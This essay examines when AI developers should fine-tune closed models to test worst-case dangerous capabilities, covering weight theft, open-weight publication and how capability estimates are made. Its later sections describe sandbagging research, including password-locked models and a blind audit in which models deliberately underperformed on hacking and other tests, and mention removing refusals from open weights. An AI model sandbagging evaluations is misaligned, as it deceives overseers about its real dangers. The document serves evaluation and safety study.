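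A company can avoid the circle by first listing the attackers that its planned security would probably not stop. Testers then assume that each attacker has already stolen the model and try to find out what that attacker could do with it, including by fine-tuning it or passing it to someone else. If the model adds little to the attacker's abilities even then, the company can leave that attacker out of its security standard. If it adds a lot, the company needs stronger security, however unlikely a theft may seem.

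The same order matters when estimating the probability of theft. If the chance of theft were 3% a year at SL3 and 0.5% a year at SL4, the chance over four years would be about 11% at SL3 and 2% at SL4. A company at SL3 can't use the 2% figure to justify skipping the fine-tuning test, because it doesn't yet have the security that figure assumes. It could use the figure after moving to SL4, but by then it would already have the security that a worrying test result might have led it to adopt.

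Moving up a level can also be slow. RAND warned that some of the changes needed for the highest levels, such as rethinking how companies build data centres, could take years. A company that first fine-tunes a model for a dangerous task a month before release may learn that it needs SL4 too late to reach that level in time. It would then have to hold the model back, keep the weights somewhere more isolated or accept the risk. Testing earlier models in the same way would give it more warning.

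Anthropic's version 3.4 shows how a developer can accept the risk. One of its thresholds covers models that could help a well-resourced team develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities, who could supply much of the expertise that fine-tuning requires. It recommends that developers of models that cross this threshold make a strong argument that attackers could not use stolen or modified weights to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require security close to SL4. For its own models, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

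Anthropic says it cannot promise more on its own because the world might be less safe if a careful developer paused while others pressed ahead. Whether or not that justifies weaker security, it doesn't justify less testing. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, whatever its competitors are doing. To keep that promise for a model that a state might steal, it needs to know what the state could modify the model to do.

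## Third ground: the same or equivalent weights may be published later

A developer may later publish the weights of a model it first offered only as a service, and anyone could then download and fine-tune them without having to steal them. Even if the developer never does this, a competitor may train and publish an equally capable model.

A company may later publish its own closed model, or a competitor may publish an equivalent one, and these possibilities give different reasons for testing. A company that publishes its own model chooses the date, and attackers get the same weights its testers worked on. If a competitor publishes an equivalent instead, the company has no control over the timing, and fine-tuning its closed model is useful only as a preview of what people may do with a different model.

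### Closed models that became downloadable

Meta's Muse Spark went from closed to open-weight in about six months. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that it was Meta's first model without open weights when it launched in April 2026, though Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, already spoke of "plans to open-source future versions". In August, Meta said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). It released them on 15 October, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

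The published weights differed from the ones Meta had launched in April. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the trade site SiliconANGLE, reports that Meta started from version 1.2 and gave it more safety training because the model would run outside the controls of Meta's service. Before the April launch, Meta had tested the original for chemical and biological, cybersecurity, and loss-of-control risks, which its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers. Anyone who had tested that original by fine-tuning it would still have needed to check the published version, which was closely related but not identical.

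Wang said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. By October its most advanced model was Muse Wonder, which customers can use only through Meta's service. If this pattern holds, a developer may publish a model once it has a better one.

The French developer Mistral published its weights much sooner. It offered Mistral Large 4 through its own service on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* gave the planned date as 27 October, and the weights appeared on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model had been closed for 23 days. Mistral planned to use the interval to let cybersecurity experts and government authorities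 test a version with fewer safety restrictions.

A model like Large 4 is closed for only one stage of its launch, so testers should treat it as open-weight from the beginning. Muse Spark was less certain, since Wang had spoken only of future versions. Neither case makes it likely that OpenAI or Anthropic will publish its flagship models, so the question for those companies is whether to test for a publication that nobody has planned.

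### Waiting until publication is planned

The obvious objection is that a company knows when it is about to publish a model's weights, so it can wait and run the worst-case test then, as it can before opening a fine-tuning service. Under OpenAI's rules, releasing weights or enabling fine-tuning can trigger a new assessment of an existing model. Waiting also saves the cost of testing models that are never published.

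The common reply is that publication is irreversible. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that copies of an open-weight model spread quickly. They found thousands of versions of advanced models on Hugging Face from which users had deliberately stripped the safeguards. If a company learns a week after publication that someone can train its model past a threshold, it can do no more about it than if the weights had been stolen.

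That is a good reason to test thoroughly before publishing the weights, and to leave a larger safety margin than a fine-tuning service would need. But it doesn't justify testing before the closed launch, because nothing irreversible happens then, and the company can still decide months later to keep the weights secret.

The objection therefore defeats the first claim, as long as the company finishes the worst-case test before it promises to publish. Companies can make that promise early. Meta announced Muse Spark 1.2 two months before releasing it, and Mistral made its promise on the day it opened the service. Larch's third tester needed several weeks of fine-tuning to reach 66, so 23 days might not be enough to fine-tune the model, prepare the data, check the result and decide what to do.

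Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's original training data, but it is too late to do so when they are preparing to publish the finished model. A company that expects to publish a model one day would do better to fine-tune an earlier one for the same dangerous tasks, so that it knows what to leave out of the next model's training data.

### The test OpenAI ran before publishing gpt-oss

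The gpt-oss study by Wallace and colleagues is the fullest public example of a worst-case test before publication. OpenAI had delayed the model's release in July 2025 for more safety testing, according to Özcan and colleagues. Wallace and colleagues asked whether gpt-oss would advance what models could do in biology and cybersecurity, how far stronger elicitation could raise its scores, and how easily others could repeat that work after release. They left out AI self-improvement because they thought the model was far from the "High" threshold there and that fine-tuning would not bring it much closer.

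They judged the results mainly by comparing gpt-oss with other models. One was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already found to be below "High" in both fields. The others were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all open-weight models from Chinese developers. If gpt-oss stayed below o3 after malicious fine-tuning, it was probably below "High" too. If it also did no better than the models people could already download, publishing it would give attackers little new.

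In biology, Wallace and colleagues gave the released gpt-oss and its retrained versions four main tests:

- **Tacit knowledge:** multiple-choice questions about know-how that specialists seldom write down.
- **ProtocolQA:** finding the error in a laboratory procedure.
- **Gryphon Free Response:** long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat.
- **TroubleshootingBench:** working out what went wrong in 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that nobody could find online.

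| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Lower | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Clearly higher |

The fine-tuned model beat the human experts on Gryphon Free Response, but the experts scored only about 20% on that test. It fell short of them on ProtocolQA, where Wallace and colleagues set the expert baseline at 54%, and four out of five experts scored no higher than that.

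SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. The gap with o3 was therefore smaller than in OpenAI's own tests.

In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 of the easier capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. They blocked websites that contained solutions. The training produced a slight gain, but gpt-oss still scored below o3 on every test except the exercises in simulated networks, where both models scored zero without hints. Other ways of drawing out the model's ability, such as training it on successful attempts by another model, added no more than four percentage points.

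Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what people could do in biology with open-weight models but would not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI took this into account when it decided to publish the weights. METR was among the outside groups that gave feedback on the work.

The comparison with the other open-weight models has a known bias. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models, and say that they therefore underestimated what attackers could do with them. This makes gpt-oss look further ahead of the other models than it was, so if the measured difference is small, the real one is probably smaller. That is reassuring on the narrow question of how much gpt-oss would add. But it also means the experiment did not measure the worst that attackers could do with the other models, which anyone could already download.

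Comparing each release with the last one can also hide a steady rise. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test with a threshold of 60, and each new release adds two points. Every developer could truthfully say that its model adds little, but the fifth release would reach the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and said developers should consider the absolute risk as well as the difference a release makes.

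### What later open-weight releases came with

Few developers followed OpenAI's example. Özcan and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. They also criticised OpenAI's approach, because the baseline for comparison changes as other companies release models and because OpenAI set the standard and judged the result without outside oversight. When they wrote in September 2025, users had already made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed.

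Meta said that Muse Spark Open had passed release criteria based on its own safety framework, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*. Passing those criteria does not show how hard anyone tried to retrain the model for harm. Mistral reported that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it had measured among open-weight models, but that rate applies only to the model as released. Mistral also acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier, as news.at reports.

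The models have become much more capable since 2025, when o3 was a reasonable ceiling for the comparison. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, a much later OpenAI model than o3, on a combined measure of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The 2025 conclusion that open-weight models added little danger was about an older, less capable generation of models.

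### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The second claim, that somebody else will publish an equivalent, depends on how long that usually takes. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the lag on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, and found an average gap of eight points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months and about seven points.

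The UK's AI Security Institute found a slightly longer lag in cybersecurity. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

Both estimates are averages over particular tests, and the lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test in which models assess photos of half-built furniture. Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on, and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same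 correction applied to Epoch's estimate, the lag would be closer to eight months than four. But the private tests can overstate the gap, because the outside companies that run open-weight models for testers sometimes run them badly.

A lag in months is also easy to misread because, as yaroslavvb explains, it compares when models reached the same level of ability. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag does not show when an open-weight model will reach 60.

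When closed models improve quickly, an open-weight model can be only months behind and still fail at tasks that the newest closed models can do. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the tasks it could do, so the testers did not have to remove refusals first.

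The largest limit of both lags for worst-case testing is that they were measured on models roughly as their developers released them. AISI acknowledged that it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. Nobody appears to have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones when testers fine-tune both for a dangerous task. An attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model might reach a closed model's ordinary score well before the next open-weight release does.

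### The case for an early warning

Waiting until publication is planned doesn't work for the second claim. OpenAI's rule applies when OpenAI releases weights. No rule requires it to reassess a closed model when a competitor is about to publish a similar one, and the competitor may give no notice. Once the equivalent model is published, anyone can fine-tune it, and it is too late to prepare.

The closed model exists months before equivalent open weights. If its developer finds that fine-tuning takes it past a threshold, governments and defenders learn that people may soon be able to do the same with open-weight models. Software companies could then hurry to fix the kinds of flaw the model was good at finding, and firms that sell synthetic DNA could tighten their checks on orders. AISI warned that the shorter lag between closed and open-weight models leaves defenders less time to prepare for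 new types of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

A helpful-only test also gives some warning, but the warning may come late. Suppose the company launches Larch in January, with its helpful-only score of 48 and its fine-tuned score of 66, and open-weight models lag four months behind. An open-weight equivalent of Larch appears in May. In June the company launches a better model that scores 63 without any special training, and its open-weight equivalent appears in October.

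| What testers measure | When a closed model first passes 60 | When an open-weight equivalent appears |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only score | June | October |
| Score after task-specific fine-tuning | January | May |

With only helpful-only scores, the company would warn in June of a danger it expected in October. A group able to repeat the fine-tuning could have had a model above the threshold since May. The fine-tuning test would have given four months' notice of that if the company had finished it by the January launch, or one month's notice if the test took three months and started at launch.

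The argument has weaknesses. Four months is a short time for a government to do anything that needs a new law, and because it is an average, the interval for a particular model could be shorter. The warning is also useless if the company keeps the result to itself. Companies have some reason to do so, because they would be paying for a test that mainly helps others, and a bad result might lead to demands for stronger safeguards on their own products.

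A company could go further and argue that its own safeguards matter less if an equivalent model is coming soon. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows something similar. If another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that field. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The clause sensibly applies only after the other model is released. Until then, the closed model may be the only one of its kind, and relaxing its safeguards would make the dangerous capability available months early.

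The prospect of an equivalent open-weight model therefore gives a company little reason to change how it protects its own model, but it does give governments a reason to want the test, and possibly to pay for it or run it themselves.

### Whether one model's result holds for another

The early-warning argument also assumes that the effects of fine-tuning on a closed model predict fairly well its effects on a different, open-weight model. There is little evidence on this, and most of it comes from the gpt-oss study.

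One comparison in the study supports the assumption. Wallace and colleagues used the same method to remove refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. The two models scored similarly on general tests and on biology, even though OpenAI had used only half as much biology-related data in gpt-oss's original training. General ability predicted biology skill well in this case. But both models came from one company, which used much the same methods for each, and the comparison covered only the removal of refusals, not the later training for biology.

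Other results from the study count against it. Fine-tuning helped gpt-oss much more in biology than in cybersecurity, where OpenAI's earlier training had already brought out most of the model's ability. Developers train their models differently, and an attacker might bring out much more ability by fine-tuning a competitor's model that had been trained less thoroughly.

Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. Arab48 reports that in Meta's own tests, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming test, below Kimi K3's 85, but was better at choosing and using tools. Two models with equivalent index scores could differ greatly in their ability to do virology or find software flaws, even before fine-tuning.

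In the Larch example, task-specific fine-tuning raised the helpful-only score by 18 points, from 48 to 66. Suppose an open-weight model also starts at 48. If its developer had already trained it heavily on laboratory problems, fine-tuning might add only five points, leaving it at 53, below the threshold of 60. If its developer had done little such training, fine-tuning might add 25 points, for a score of 73. Larch's 66 would be a sensible first estimate for either model, but the error could be large enough to change the decision.

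The guess is more trustworthy as a warning than as reassurance. If a team trains Larch past the threshold, it has shown that this is possible with a model of about that ability, and someone may manage it with another. If the team fails, the cause could be specific to Larch. For instance, its developer may have removed dangerous biology from the training data, while the developer of the open-weight model left it in. A low score after fine-tuning is therefore strong evidence about Larch but much weaker evidence about a model the testers have never seen.

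Researchers reported in 2026 that the outputs of safeguarded models can raise an open-weight model's harmful capability. A company that checks only whether its own model refuses harmful requests could therefore miss part of what that model adds to open-weight models' capabilities.

The open-weight model itself would still need testing. Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model they compared with gpt-oss, and a government institute would probably have the same problem with each new release. But a team that has already fine-tuned a closed model to test for the same danger has the questions, training data and tools ready. It could start on the open-weight model the day the weights appear, beginning with the tasks on which the closed model improved most.

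## What a fine-tuning test proves, and when caution can replace it

Customers, thieves and people who download published weights may all be able to retrain a model for harm. Fine-tuning a closed model can also help testers estimate what ordinary users could get from it, even if no outsider can ever fine-tune it. The model may have an ability that the testers' prompts don't bring out, and a customer who writes a better prompt may find it after release.

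An ability can stay hidden by accident. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues) mentions models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A model may also sandbag, meaning it performs below its real ability on a test. A developer could train it to do this to fool an auditor, or it could learn to do so in training without anyone intending it. If Larch was sandbagging when it got 48 answers correct, a customer might get more than 48 without changing any weights.

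### Models locked with a password

Hidden abilities are hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows what is hidden. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding abilities themselves. They trained a capable model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. They could then use the password to measure the model's full ability, and check how much of it each method recovered without the password.

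Better prompts recovered almost nothing. The experimenters tried worked examples, simple jailbreaks and password guesses, but only guesses very close to the real password helped.

Fine-tuning did much better. On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, training on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice tasks needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model less to learn from than a full solution. Training on one subject often recovered hidden ability in others, even when each subject had its own password.

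The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the experimenters used answers from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed the weaker one but often stayed well below its full ability, however many answers they added. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which relied on examples from an earlier Claude. Testers will face the same problem whenever a model may be better at a task than anyone who can write examples for it.

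The experimenters also tried rewards, for cases where testers can recognise a good answer but can't write one. In one version, they had the model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the 64 best attempts, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the model's programming ability, provided the locked model sometimes got a problem right before this training. It worked much less well in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model that could hardly do any mathematics, because there were few correct attempts to reward.

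A follow-up experiment used a stronger lock called circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to use the hidden ability. Prompting could still recover the model's knowledge on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related science, but only further training worked on programming tasks.

These are early results from small models, and a password is a much simpler rule than whatever might hide an ability in a real model. The experimenters had also trained their models directly on the strong answers, which may have made those answers easy to bring back. In a simplified task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. The experiments also concern only abilities that some prompt could release, so they can't show what new skills an attacker could teach.

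### A blind test in 2025

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder version of the problem. One team at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests. The other three were honest but had odd habits that might make them look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives. Another team had to work out which models were underperforming.

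In 160 hours without fine-tuning, the investigators judged only one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, they judged two correctly. That is still a poor result, but the fine-tuning worked much better than their verdicts suggest. Of the two underperforming models, Cedar did badly on many tests and Oak only on a set of hacking challenges.

| Training method | Effect on Cedar | Effect on Oak's hacking score |
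|---|---|---|
| Training to stop refusing requests | No gain | No gain |
| One worked answer from a different test | Large gains in most cases | Almost no gain |
| One worked answer from the same test | Full recovery | Gain of about 35 points |

The investigators missed Oak because they ran out of time to train it on the hacking challenges; a later analysis found the 35-point gain. They also wrongly suspected some honest models, partly because training sometimes raised those models' scores too, in one case by 10 points. Taylor and colleagues concluded that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. Removing it is enough for someone trying to rule out a dangerous ability. If Larch's score rises from 48 to 66, the company needs to act on the 66 whether or not Larch was sandbagging.

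Training against refusals did not recover hidden abilities in Cedar and Oak. Both models stopped refusing almost completely, but their scores on most tests fell. Earlier experiments had recovered hidden abilities this way, though often with training data much closer to the tests. A model can therefore comply with every request and still do worse than it could, which is a problem for anyone relying on a helpful-only model.

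Both underperforming models came from the same Llama model, and all the tests had clear right answers. The team had also trained the models directly to underperform, so they did it without writing any reasoning that could give them away. A model that worked out for itself when to sandbag might be easier to catch, or it might resist fine-tuning.

### When a failed attempt is good evidence

If a fine-tuned model completes a dangerous task, the testers have shown that it can, but if it fails, they need a further argument to support a rule-out claim, which is a claim that the model stays below a threshold even for an attacker with stated resources. According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, that argument has to assume that the testers are at least as good as the attackers they stand in for, and that the model does at least as well in the test as it would in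 real use.

A team of 100 full-time contractors can probably bring more labour and skill to fine-tuning a model than any lone terrorist. But Redwood Research doubts that any team could stand in for everyone who might improve a published model over the following years, so a team's failed attempt is better evidence while the weights are secure and the company can retest.

The assumption about the model needs more support. A developer that has only prompted a helpful-only version can argue as follows:

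1. We have listed every plausible reason why the model might do worse in the test than in use.
2. Training it to be helpful removes most of those reasons.
3. The reasons that remain are unlikely to apply.

A lingering reluctance to do harm would probably show up across many tasks, so helpful-only training that includes some dangerous requests should remove it. But sandbagging on a few important tests might never show up during that training, so the developer has to argue separately that it is unlikely. Redwood Research suggests checking whether the model can come up with sandbagging strategies, whether its scores fall below the trend of earlier models, and whether it fails easy questions while passing hard ones.

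When the post appeared, its author thought models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging, which is harder to assume now. Taylor and colleagues cite studies in which frontier models recognised that they were being tested or adjusted their performance to match a weaker system. The investigators found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers, because its makers had trained it to copy the mistakes of a real weaker model.

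A developer that has fine-tuned the model for the task can use a different argument:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training penalises it for underperforming.
3. The penalty is strong enough to remove the behaviour.

Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five and test it on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test half, the training may not change its performance on that task. This happened when Oak trained on other subjects. The training tasks therefore need to be close to the test tasks, but not the same ones.

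The training may also fail to penalise underperformance, because graders may not be able to tell a good answer from the model's best, or because the people writing the examples may be worse at the task than the model. Copying people can also make a model worse. On one set of AI research tasks, models checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, and a model trained to work like the experts might lose that advantage.

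Even a well-aimed penalty may not be enough if testers can use only a handful of examples. If they train the model with rewards, it might never try the successful approach, so there would be nothing to reinforce. Testers can reduce this risk by suggesting approaches and checking that the model follows them.

Testers can use locked models to check their own methods. The company could train a copy of Larch to get 20 questions right instead of 48, then ask a separate team to recover the missing ability without the password. If the team gets the copy back to 48 or higher, a failure to raise the original's score with the same methods is fairly good evidence that the original can't score higher. If the team gets the copy only to 30, that failure is weak evidence. This check can only show that a method recovers ability the company already knew about.

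### Does the score measure the model or the training data?

Fine-tuning can also produce a high score that is weak evidence about the original model. If testers trained a model on a billion tokens of virology papers, it would probably do much better on a test of virology knowledge, even if its original training had included the same papers. With enough data, perhaps any model would pass any test, and the score would then measure how much effort the testers put into the data.

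The sandbagging experiment contains small examples of this. After seeing one winning game of tic-tac-toe, most of the models won almost every time. The opponent always played the same way, so a model only had to repeat the moves it had seen. In a subtler case, the password raised Oak's hacking score by 13 points, but training on one example raised it by about 35 points, which means much of that larger gain must have come from something other than removing the lock.

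Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, proposed a way to tell the two kinds of gain apart. They start from how much each correct answer surprises the model, measured in bits. An answer the model thought likely has a low surprise, and one it thought unlikely has a high surprise. Let sᵢ be the model's surprise at the answer to training example i just before it trains on that example. Let L be its average surprise on new questions once training is over. The excess description length, or EDL, after n examples is:

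EDL = (s₁ − L) + (s₂ − L) + … + (sₙ − L)

This is roughly the amount of useful information the model has taken from the training data. Suppose a model can already do a task and only needs an example to show which task is wanted. Its surprise might be 8 bits on the first example and 2 on each of the next three, with L also at 2. The EDL is then 6 bits, all from the first example. Another model has to learn the task from scratch. Its surprise falls slowly, averaging 5 bits over 40 examples, before it also reaches an L of 2. Its EDL is 40 × 3, or 120 bits. The two models end up equally good at the task, but the second needed 20 times as much information from the training data.

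*Bits That Count* reports experiments in which bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform equally well. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how many weights need to change instead, and reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between an original model and a fully fine-tuned one.

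These results support the idea that attackers with few resources may be able to bring out an existing ability but not teach a new one. But the theory of Donoway and colleagues covers only supervised fine-tuning, and its results depend on the training method. Early results can also be misleading when a model is only learning how to format its answers. The largest models in the experiments they describe had 14 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have.

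### Controls for a fine-tuning test

Testers can deal with most of the objection by keeping the test questions, and preferably closely similar ones, out of the training data. In the Larch example, they could train the model on cell-culture problems from one group of laboratories and test it on problems from another group. A model that has memorised solutions would gain little on the new problems.

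They should also fix the budget in advance and match it to a particular attacker. If the company is worried about a small criminal group, it might allow the testers 500 examples from public sources and $50,000 of computing. For a state, it might allow 50,000 examples, some written by specialists. Without a fixed budget, testers could keep adding data until the score passed the threshold, or stop early when they liked the result.

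The choice of training data can matter even when the amount is fixed. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained the same small model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. Its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. An attacker would look for the best data, so a worst-case test should try several datasets and use the highest score.

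A comparison model helps show how much of the danger comes from the model being tested. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) showed in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that comparisons mislead when some models have had more practice than others at the kind of task being tested. Their institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that newer models seemed to use computing power better than older ones, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for this practice. The remedy is to give every model the same training before the test.

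Wang and Heckel found a similar effect among models specialised in mathematical reasoning. The specialised models' reported scores averaged about 27 points higher than those of the mathematics model they came from. After all of the models had the same practice, the gap almost vanished. Only the models that had learned from the answers of a much stronger model kept their lead.

Suppose testers give Larch and a public open-weight model the same training on the same virology data, with the threshold still at 60. Two results are possible:

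| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Larch | 48 | 66 |
| Public model, possible result A | 40 | 63 |
| Public model, possible result B | 40 | 45 |

In result A, anyone with the data can already get past the threshold using a public model, so a thief would gain little from Larch. The company shouldn't report this as good news, because it is a reason for alarm about the data and the public model. In result B, the same data improves the public model only a little, so Larch itself supplies most of the missing capability, and the case for protecting its weights is much stronger. In either case, a public model that hasn't been fine-tuned on the data would be a poor comparison. The gpt-oss study had this weakness because OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models.

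Wang and Heckel also tried training that adds almost no outside knowledge. They gave the model one question with its correct answer, then had it answer many others and rewarded answers that matched its most common answer to each question. On a test of clinical diagnosis, this raised models with low initial scores to about the accuracy of doctors. Since the training included only one correct answer, most of the gain must have come from knowledge already in the model. To check that the models had not just adapted to particular questions, they trained models on half of a mathematics test and tested them on the other half, and the scores were almost the same. The method suits tests with short answers that a program can compare. It would be hard to use on a long laboratory plan, and a model that usually gets a question wrong would be trained to repeat the mistake.

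The objection is weakest when a real attacker could get the same data, because a thief can use an ability whether fine-tuning brought it out or taught it. Training also can't raise every score at will. Even after gpt-oss was trained to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, it still scored below the human experts. Adding data helps a model much more on a test of factual knowledge than on one that requires it to solve unfamiliar practical problems.

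### Leaving a safety margin

A company that doesn't want to fine-tune every model can leave a safety margin below the threshold, sized according to how much fine-tuning improved its earlier models.

Suppose Larch's developer has fine-tuned five earlier models on the same kind of virology problems, and they gained 4, 7, 9, 12 and 15 points. The developer sets the margin at 15, the largest gain so far. Larch scores 48 without special training, and adding the margin gives 63, so the developer treats it as over the threshold of 60. That is the right decision, even though Larch's real gain of 18 is larger than the margin.

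The company was a little lucky. If Larch is like a random draw from the same group as the five earlier models, each of the six is equally likely to have the largest gain, so the chance that Larch's gain exceeds the margin is one in six, or about 17%. To lower that to 5%, the company would need measurements from 19 earlier models. The calculation also assumes that new models respond to fine-tuning much as old ones did, which might not be true if the developer changes how it trains them.

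Margins work best for models that are far from the threshold. If a model scores 15, fine-tuning would have to add 45 points to reach the threshold of 60, and the company can reasonably skip the test. If a model scores 55, even a small margin puts it over the threshold. Between those extremes, a company that uses a large margin will often classify a harmless model as dangerous, and fine-tuning the model may cost less than the safeguards it would otherwise need.

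A margin based on ordinary fine-tuning gains gives little protection against sandbagging, because a model that deliberately performs far below its ability could score 15 and still be dangerous. The company would need other evidence that the model isn't sandbagging, or would have to train it on at least a few examples of the task to find out.

### Treating the model as over the threshold

A company can also skip the proof and apply the stronger safeguards. OpenAI has done this by classifying models as "High" out of caution. Anthropic's 2025 policy required this whenever the company could not show that a model was below a threshold.

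Precaution is a good substitute for the test when the company takes every measure that a bad result would have required. If it adds filters to its chatbot without improving the security of its weights, it has guarded against misuse by customers but not by someone who steals the model. If it also improves the security of its weights, proving that the model is over the threshold wouldn't change the company's precautions, and the testers can work on something else.

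Without a fine-tuning test, the company won't know whether the model is just over the threshold or far beyond it, and it can't give early warning about similar open-weight models. It may also be using safeguards that the model doesn't need. If the model stayed below the threshold in a good fine-tuning test, that result could justify removing them.

Accepting that a model has crossed one threshold also leaves open whether it has crossed the next. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's first chemical and biological threshold but not its second. A fine-tuning test could add little to the decision about the first, because Anthropic had already accepted that the model had crossed it. The finding about the second is a rule-out claim, which needs much stronger evidence.

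That evidence is also harder to get because the second threshold, for help with developing new weapons, assumes a well-funded expert team that could fine-tune the model. Testers who only prompted a helpful-only model would simulate a less capable attacker.

Assuming as a precaution that a model has crossed the second threshold would be hard, because that threshold calls for the SL4-like security that Anthropic says it can't promise alone. A company that may be unable or unwilling to provide the required safeguards can't easily assume the worst instead of testing, so it has more reason to find out whether the model is below the threshold.

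Whether caution can replace a fine-tuning test may change from one model to the next. Suppose the company has a second virology threshold at 85. When Larch scores 48, the company treats it as having crossed the first threshold, 60, as a precaution. Fine-tuning later raises Larch's score to 66, which leaves the safeguards unchanged and is still 19 points below the second threshold. A year later, a successor scores 72 without fine-tuning. If fine-tuning adds 18 points again, the successor reaches 90 and crosses the second threshold. The company therefore needs to fine-tune the successor more than it needed to fine-tune Larch, and it should start before release, while it still has time to improve its security.

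### When the test is worth its cost

A company can compare the likely benefit of a fine-tuning test with its cost. The benefit is:

chance that a dangerous outsider gets access × chance that the test changes the safeguards × harm that the new safeguards would avoid

Suppose no one has fine-tuned Larch yet, and the company has not conceded that it could cross the threshold. With the 11% chance of theft from the earlier example, the chance that the weights reach someone who would retrain them for mass harm is about 1%. The company thinks there is a 40% chance that fine-tuning could take Larch over the threshold, and a 50% chance that its testers would show this if it were true. The chance that the test changes the safeguards is therefore 40% of 50%, or 20%. If someone did misuse the model, the company expects that stronger safeguards would avoid $5 billion of harm on average. The expected benefit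 of the test is 0.01 × 0.2 × $5 billion, or $10 million.

The test costs $2 million, and delaying the release costs another $3 million. There is a 20% chance of a bad result, in which case stronger safeguards will cost $20 million, so they add $4 million to the expected cost. That brings the total to $9 million, and on these invented figures the test is just worth doing.

| Situation | Chance of access | Chance the test changes the safeguards | Expected benefit | Expected cost |
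|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch, as above | 1% | 20% | $10 million | $9 million |
| Same test, finished without delaying release | 1% | 20% | $10 million | $6 million |
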